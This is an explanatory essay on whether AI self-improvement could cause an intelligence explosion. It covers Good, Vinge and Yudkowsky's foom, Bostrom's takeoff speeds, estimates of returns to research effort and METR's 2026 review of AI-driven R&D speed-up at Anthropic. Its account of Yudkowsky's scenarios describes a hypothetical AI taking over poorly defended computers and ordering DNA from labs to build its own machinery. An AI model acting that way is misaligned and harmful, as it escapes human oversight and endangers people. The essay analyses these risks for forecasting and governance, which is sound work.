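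Vinge described himself as a rampant technological optimist, but he still wished he were a thousand years away from these events instead of twenty. Good had worried about what goals self-improving machines would have. Vinge added that people might have only days to react if those goals were wrong.

Some early writers tried to calculate a timescale for takeoff. Chalmers traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Yudkowsky noted that computing speed was doubling every two years of researchers' work. If human-level AI systems did that work, the first doubling would take two years. The AI systems would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time an infinite number of doublings would have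 happened.

Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers says, though the process could still go a long way before it reached a physical limit. The more practical problem is that thinking is only part of the work. Each new chip needs a factory, and a factory doesn't get built twice as fast because its designers think twice as fast. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the community site that Yudkowsky helped to start, similarly suggests that self-improvement might take years or decades because an AI may depend on feedback from the world, which arrives in real time. Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article obsolete and dropped the argument.

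### Yudkowsky's case for foom

In the 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected, he replaced it with an argument based on feedback instead of a hardware trend. He compared the feedback to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who holds £100 at 10 percent and spends the interest each year will have received £500 after 50 years and still has the £100. If she reinvests the interest, she has more than £11,700. A constant investment yields *y = mt*, while reinvestment gives *dy/dt = my*, so *y* grows exponentially.

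For centuries, people have used knowledge to produce more knowledge, with impressive results. But they have never been able to use it to redesign the human brain, which has changed little in ten thousand years. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would improve its ability to invent as well as add to its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop would almost certainly either stall, because each improvement led to too little further improvement, or accelerate explosively. A smooth, moderate rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

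Evolution was his main evidence that the loop would not slow to a halt. Human ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in some five million years, and the later stages were not drastically harder than the earlier ones. He wrote in 2013 that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. If each step up in intelligence were ten times as hard as the last, the fossil record should show that kind of slowdown. He also pointed to how much more humans have achieved than chimpanzees, who share most of their DNA and much of their brain anatomy, as a hint that a few last changes to a design can have enormous effects.

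He called that a light hint, since many changes can happen in several million years. I think the fossil evidence is stronger than that, but it is relevant to only half of the claim. It suggests that finding greater intelligence need not become prohibitively difficult, but it can't show how fast an AI would find it, because evolution took millions of years over each step.

Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because software can do things that brains can't. An AI that was improving itself slowly might take over thousands of poorly defended computers, or rent them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as quick at improving itself, that would be a large jump, and every later improvement would run on the bigger system. He expected another jump when AI systems came to understand the theory of AI as well as human researchers do. He declined to put any of this into equations,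 because he thought real events would be full of bottlenecks and windfalls that no tidy curve could capture. But he did commit to a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

In 2013 he recast the issue as one of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself again. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

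The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi's 28 minutes allowed 14 doublings, an increase of about 16,000 times, which would have taken 1.4 seconds at the faster rate. Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy, and a uranium pile is a poor model of a mind. But the example shows that the return on each cycle is separate from the time each cycle takes, and that the time determines whether anyone can intervene.

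He then described how the future might go for different values of *k*:

- In an *intelligence fizzle*, *k* is less than 1. Improvements get harder so quickly that even millions of artificial geniuses add little, and life goes on much as before.
- In an *intelligence combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1. AI systems join the world economy gradually and speed it up until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and thought it would give people some chance to react.
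- In an *intelligence explosion*, *k* is well above 1 and the cycles are short. The AI improves its own software, gets hold of more hardware, works out how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours. With the resulting proteins it starts to build molecular machinery of its own.

The intelligence explosion is also called "foom", and the details of that scenario have not aged well. It had a self-improving AI working out how proteins fold, but AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, with no takeoff before or after. This suggests that AI can solve hard scientific problems one at a time without first going through runaway self-improvement, though one wrong detail doesn't refute the argument for a takeoff.

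The combustion is not very reassuring, even though Yudkowsky offers it as the scenario in which people can cope. An economy that doubled every year would be growing far faster than any in the history of boilers, cars or drugs. The scenario also doesn't require one AI to be ahead of the rest. In the same paper, Yudkowsky asked whether one AI or a worldwide population of them could pass the critical point, so even in his own terms, fast self-improvement need not be concentrated in a single AI.

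### How long would people have to respond?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI would take to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and asked what people could do in that time. The last column of the table compares these classes with how long people took to adapt to earlier inventions.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people would have time for | Past corrections that would have fitted |
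|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Trying policies one after another, training experts, building new institutions | Steamboat boilers (36 years), motor cars (66 years) |
| Moderate | Months or years | Using the laws and institutions they already have, with little time to design new ones | Elixir Sulfanilamide (9 months), perhaps thalidomide (5 years) |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had prepared beforehand | None |

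Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. He treated a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he called *recalcitrance*. Once an AI was doing most of the work on itself, every gain in ability would add to the effort, so only a steep rise in recalcitrance could keep progress slow. Yudkowsky's comparison to reinvested interest makes the same argument and rests on the same unproved assumption about returns.

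The middle row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Congress could act on the elixir so quickly because it already had a bill. In a moderate takeoff, the corrections that arrived in time would probably also be ones that somebody had worked out before the harm was obvious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a takeoff of this kind, in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years and people face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If that progress happened over five years, fifteen years' worth of new technology would arrive in the nine months that Congress took to act.

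Bostrom's takeoff durations differ somewhat from the time people would have to respond. He measures from when AI reaches roughly human level to when it is far superhuman. If weaker systems cause obvious harm years before that period starts, people might have good rules in place even for a fast takeoff. But an AI might be able to do irreparable damage well before it is far superhuman, and then the time to respond would be shorter than the takeoff.

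### The same loop in 49 years or 49 weeks

Good makes a strong case that a loop is possible. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine should be able to build a better one. But his argument is equally consistent with a slow or fast pace. The hundredfold rise in intelligence over 49 generations would take 49 years if each generation took a year, which is longer than Americans took to regulate steamboat boilers. It would take less than a year if each generation took a week, and seven weeks if each took a day.

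The case for treating AI differently depends on self-improvement being fast and correction coming too late. Fast self-improvement doesn't guarantee late correction, because AI might speed up correction too. In 1962 Good expected machines to help solve the problems they caused, and a docile AI that could design its successor could presumably also look for faults in it. But much of correction can go only as fast as people and biological processes allow. Legislators have to agree, courts have to hear both sides, and a drug that harms unborn children takes months to do so however clever the scientists are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that self-improvement would probably speed up AI's capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to understand and respond. It also warns that bigger jumps between released models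 would deprive people of the chance to learn from the ill effects of the models in between.

The speed of self-improvement depends partly on what developers choose to do. The paper mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Either would make each round of self-improvement take longer and leave more time for correction. Vinge in 1993 and Good in 1998 both thought competition would make such restraint impossible, but neither offered much evidence.

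## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Chalmers and Yudkowsky both saw that an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, but neither had a figure for it. Researchers have since tried to estimate one, using methods that economists developed to study research in general. They call it the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, and it is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

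Most of this work looks at software and holds the supply of chips fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the programs that give a model its tools. Companies can use better software almost at once, but they have to wait for factories to make better chips, so the software loop could run fastest. When software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able AI.

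### Harder ideas against more researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress fades because the number of papers needed for each doubling triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

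Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the work keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in this version too, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Suppose the efficiency of software, S, grows as R to the power r, where R is all the research effort so far.

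1. Doubling S requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last.
2. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, so each doubling has twice as many researchers working on it as the last.
3. Dividing the work by the workforce, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

The table starts from a first doubling of six months, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of the pace of AI software progress in 2025.

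| r | Next three doublings | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months | About 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months | About 26 months |

With an r of 1.5, the endless series adds up to about 29 months, by which time the software would be infinitely efficient. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation had the same flaw of reaching infinity in a finite time. Physical limits would cut the series off, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much and at some point no better program exists. As software nears that point, r has to fall below 1, and eventually to 0.

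Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Forethought expects plenty of room for improvement, since humans are presumably the first animals clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. The first AI able to do all AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, so brains are some evidence that more efficient learning is possible. A limit a thousandfold above the starting point would hardly affect people living through the fast series, because a thousandfold is about ten doublings, and the first ten take 26 of the 29 months.

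A fading loop can still be very fast. All the times in the table scale with the first doubling, and Forethought expects that the number of AI researchers might have cut the doubling time to a month or two by the time AI can do all the work. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in about ten months. Progress would slow throughout that period, but few of the corrections to boilers, cars or medicines were made that quickly. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out AI advancing faster than society can adapt.

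The value of r also affects how concentrated progress becomes. Suppose one company automates its research three months before an otherwise identical rival, and neither learns from the other. If r is 1.5, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts, and nearly 8 times as efficient after 26 months. If r is 0.7, the lead shrinks from about 1.45 times to about 1.2 times over the same period. The gap would be narrower if the companies copied each other or staff moved between them, but an accelerating loop still favours whoever starts first, even without a sudden jump.

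### How people estimate r

AI systems have not yet done all of AI research, so the estimates of r come from years when humans did it. Researchers compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. In one rough estimate, which covers algorithms of all kinds, in AI and outside it, median efficiency on large problems rose by about 28 percent a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought, which made this estimate, warns readers to be especially skeptical of it.

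Using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, the research group Epoch AI estimated a median r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems.

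Forethought then raised the estimate to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because several kinds of improvement multiply one another and because efficiency figures don't count abilities that earlier systems lacked. It then cut the guess to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and in a software-only loop computing power stays fixed.

These adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are large enough to determine whether progress speeds up or fades. If the first doubling takes six months, an r of 2 gives a thousandfold improvement in about 20 months. With an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the same improvement takes more than 500 years. So the best guess of 2025 included both an explosion and something close to a standstill.

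### A year's progress in five weeks

The most prominent estimate since then comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9, and say that a year's worth of progress at today's pace could come to take about five weeks. Each figure comes with important conditions.

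Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated these values of r in 2025 for three fields of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and, for language models, 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last lies entirely above 1.

The five weeks come from a growth model. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. The model is

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at once. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as A rises if λ is bigger than β. That is the same condition as before, with r equal to λ/β.

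Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is a little over ten times as fast as today. The five weeks are therefore based on the pace reached after almost a year and a half of full automation. That would require r to stay steady while software became about 500 times better, with no shortage of data or of chips for experiments.

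The λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers working at once produce about 2.6 times as much. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth economists usually put λ at 1 or less because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. (That paper uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as the r used here, but the two values aren't interchangeable.) If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, but the conclusion would still hold.

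Another simplification has the opposite effect. The first doubling of 4.5 months reflects the speed of today's research, which still depends mostly on people, and the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. Adding that much research labor would presumably shorten the first doubling.

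Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, and its values of r come from the same research group as most of Forethought's, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks. Both papers also measure how efficiently developers can *train* an AI, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how efficiently they can *run* it. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running.

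### Do better ideas need more chips?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes *compute*, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. A software loop would multiply the number of researchers, but they would have to share the same chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore corrected their figures for this, which puts the central estimates below 1.

The paper uses a standard formula from economics, in which research output is labour to the power one-third times compute to the power two-thirds. The exponents come from its estimate that about two-thirds of AI research spending goes on compute. Output grows tenfold if labour and compute both grow tenfold, but only about doubles if labour alone does. If the supply of chips is fixed, the effective r is a third of the original, so a range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes about 0.4 to 0.6. Each doubling would then take between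 1.5 and 2.8 times as long as the last, and the loop would fade quickly.

Even that formula may overstate the strength of the loop, because it assumes extra labour always helps. If each researcher needs a fixed number of chips to do useful work, adding researchers without adding chips will eventually contribute nothing, whatever the value of r.

Forethought replies that better software lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If someone found a way to train a model the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps only if experiments of a fixed size stay informative, because the same efficiency gains also let a company train much more powerful models on its main cluster. If researchers have to test an idea at, say, a hundredth of the scale of the leading model, the number of tests they can run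 on the same chips doesn't rise. Chan and colleagues report a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which found that the outcome depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading training runs. If they do, a software explosion looks impossible on the limited data available, but nobody has established whether they do.

Much of the dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict large results. There is some evidence that they can, because OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute, so researchers confined to small experiments might have underrated it. Historical estimates of r may also be biased for the same reason, since some gains that seem to come from researchers'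 ingenuity may have depended on chips becoming more plentiful.

Forethought lists other ways around the shortage. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as prompting. These would all help, but nobody has shown that they would make up for a threefold cut in r. The threefold cut, however, is based on how companies divided their spending when nearly all the labour was human. Both sides are extrapolating a long way, because no laboratory has increased its number of researchers a thousandfold without adding chips.

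More data could narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Training runs take time

Even with enough chips, a leading model can take three months or more to train. In the series with an r of 1.5, the fifth doubling would have to take 2.4 months. If every doubling needed a full three-month training run, the acceleration would stop there.

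Progress would still be fast, because one doubling every three months is a sixteenfold improvement each year. The first ten doublings would take about three years instead of 26 months, much less time than Americans took to regulate boilers or cars. A three-month training run rules out Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" for anything that requires a new model, but a takeoff over a few years is still possible.

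Training runs could also get shorter. Forethought suggests that if software became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its training runs a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Companies choose the length of a run partly by weighing delay against cost, and they would want shorter runs if a model was likely to be out of date by the time it was finished. They can also improve a model after its main training, without starting again.

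*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines this constraint mathematically, calling the time needed to go once round the loop the *generation time*. It shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum length, growth can't do this, however large the gains in each round. The usual equations leave out this limit because they treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain feeding back into the research immediately.

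How long each round of improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. Redesigning the program around a model can take seconds, developing a better method for its main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops also made progress.

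On the paper's account, therefore, progress would plausibly start at today's human pace and accelerate as AI takes over the research. When the loop can't get any shorter, progress would settle into steady doublings at a much higher speed, and then level off. For a society trying to adapt, the time each of those doublings takes would matter far more than whether the curve was ever heading for infinity. Software efficiency that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with about 1.4-fold if it doubles every two years.

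### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would sustain its growth, and diminishing returns are one of his main reasons. In many fields, researchers find the easy improvements first and then need increasing effort to keep the same pace. Chan and colleagues accept this pattern and cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples.

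The estimates of r already account for ideas getting harder to find, though. In the toy model, ideas get harder to find both when progress fades and when it accelerates. Hardware, a classic example of ideas getting harder to find, has had a high r. Davidson had earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research halved the cost of computing power about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips that AI uses. Those figures may be too high. They also include spending on equipment as well as on researchers, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for AI software. Chip-makers had to keep adding people and money because better chips didn't provide more engineers, whereas better AI software would, in effect, add researchers by itself.

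Thorstad's objection is stronger as a warning about the future. Past data can't rule out that difficulty will rise more steeply in the next ten doublings than in the last ten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that once a model allows returns to change, no finite stretch of progress can show whether growth will run away.

Whether returns seem to diminish also depends on the scale of measurement. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, use a logarithmic scale. Chess programs' ratings rise by similar amounts each year, which people sometimes describe as linear progress, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have been growing exponentially.

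Ramez Naam, a science fiction author and futurist who is usually very optimistic about technology, made the most severe recent estimate against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That is a larger shortfall than in Ho and Whitfill's corrected central figures, which fall short by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.5 if r measures the loop's strength.

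The economist Noah Smith published Naam's essay on his blog and summarised its argument in a later post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). According to Smith, Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, though other evidence from AI companies suggests otherwise. The limits on what AI can automate today are weak evidence about a loop in which it does everything. The claim about shrinking speed-ups is more serious, because it would still apply after full automation.

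Naam expects AI progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Even if he is right to doubt an intelligence explosion, AI could still outpace the rules that govern it.

Smith describes two other positions in this disagreement. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI was unreliable at sums with four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open questions, in 2026. He thinks both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that both offer answers AI can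 check and practise on.

The comparison with mathematics fits some AI research better than the rest. An AI can check in minutes whether a program runs faster, so it can practise on thousands of such problems, but it can't practise that often on design changes to a model that takes three months to train. Data raises a similar difficulty. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, so further gains depend on AI systems learning from their own attempts. That has worked well for code and mathematics, but in biology the feedback comes from slower, more expensive experiments.

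### Loops that include the chips

All these estimates hold chips fixed, which simplifies the problem but rules out some ways around the compute shortage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops by what the AI improves. The software loop alone could drive a software intelligence explosion. Adding the chip technology loop gives what the paper calls an AI-technology explosion, and adding the chip production loop as well gives a full-stack explosion.

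| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one round | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, fine-tuning | Seconds to months | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and ways of making them | Years, or decades for new manufacturing methods | Factories able to make the new chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips, for example through robots that make them | Years | Construction, machinery and materials |

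Two loops can accelerate when linked even if neither would alone. Suppose software has an r of 0.7 and chip technology an r of 0.5, so each would fade without the other. The size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. When cumulative research in both fields doubles, software improves by a factor of 2^0.7 and chips by 2^0.5. Together they multiply the workforce by 2^1.2, which is more than double. The combined loop therefore has an effective r of 1.2 and accelerates.

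Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a much fuller model of linked research sectors in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). Their model includes tasks that AI can't yet do, which can hold back a whole field. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The limit rises as the human share shrinks, reaching twenty times when that share is a twentieth. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

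The objection that experiments need compute would be weaker if AI also improved chips and helped to make more of them. Ho and Whitfill's correction cuts r by two-thirds because the chips stay fixed while the number of researchers grows. If compute for experiments grew too, less of the correction would apply.

However, the sum of 0.7 and 0.5 assumes that a better chip reaches the data centre as soon as someone has designed it. In practice a company has to manufacture it, and may have to build a factory first. An explosion that needed all three loops could therefore be more likely than a software explosion but slower, at least in its early years. Legislators and regulators would then have some time to adapt, and they could watch for new chip factories, which are large and take years to build.

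A software loop could run in existing data centres. Companies use their newest AI systems for their own research before releasing them, so much of the acceleration could happen before outsiders saw any of it. Forethought warns that rules based on how much compute was used to train an AI system would also go out of date, because each year's software would get more ability out of the same chips.

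## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The estimates of *r* come from years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026 AI was doing a good share of it at the leading companies, so researchers could look for the effect directly. People who say that AI is speeding up its own development can mean three different things:

1. AI does useful work in AI research.
2. That work has made AI progress faster than it used to be.
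3. Progress keeps getting faster, because better AI does more of the work, and that leads to better AI again.

An intelligence explosion requires all three. One can consistently believe that AI has sped up progress and that progress will now level off at the higher speed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest evidence on the rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. It also interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice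 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one number. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, because it knew when most employees had started using them.

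| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the benchmark scores alone are compatible with hardly any speed-up. METR's judgement of about 2, which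 most of the team shared, also drew on other evidence from inside the company.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up isn't real. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the speed-up.

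Anthropic might also have made one big jump and then continued at its earlier pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models were consistent with this explanation, with the jump at Claude Mythos, a model from April 2026. But the later, unreleased models continued along the steeper line, which doesn't fit a single jump. Adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

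### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. It thought that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

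The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. METR mostly observed people doing research with a great deal of help from AI. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

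Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. They leave the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

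*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR assessed the one that worries economists most, the shortage of chips for experiments.

METR's independence is also open to question. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

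However, METR's result was awkward for Anthropic. In August, as Brinsa recounts, the company had published a document saying that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The claim was more tentative in an unpublished version, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The result also seems to have been higher than the evaluators expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

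### Twice the progress takes much more than twice the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The first concerns the sources of progress. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI has sped up the work on algorithms, while training compute has kept growing at its old pace. Suppose compute and algorithms used to contribute one unit of progress each per year. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three units from algorithms, three times as much as before, because compute still contributes only one. If algorithms used to contribute two of three units, they would need to contribute five of six, or 2.5 times as much. Allowing for uncertainty,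 Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must be two to three times as fast as before to double the total.

The second step accounts for the chips that researchers also need to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the output without extra chips therefore takes four to nine times the labour. The formula that Chan and colleagues used gives labour an exponent of only one-third, which would raise the answer to eight to 27 times.

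Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To stay at the doubled rate, a company needs its research labour to grow faster than hiring alone would allow, so AI's contribution has to keep growing. Cotra estimates that after several months at the higher rate, AI must be multiplying research labour about tenfold. She compares this to every researcher having ten days for each calendar day.

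In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure's closeness to Cotra's tenfold estimate adds little support, since her assumptions could just as easily have produced 5 or 25. Her argument is more useful for showing that employees could work 12 times faster while the company progresses only twice as fast.

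Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which bears on Cotra's first step. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable models of their time, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute they took. If algorithms supplied, say, four-fifths of past progress, algorithmic progress would have to become only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace. By Cotra's square-root rule, that would initially take about five times the labour, which is near the bottom of her range.

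Kaplan's account supports one part of the case for a software explosion, since it means that the largest part of progress is also the part AI can most easily speed up. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may run many experiments to find the method it uses in one training run that takes fairly little compute. The low training compute of the finished models therefore doesn't show that researchers could have found the same algorithms with fewer chips.

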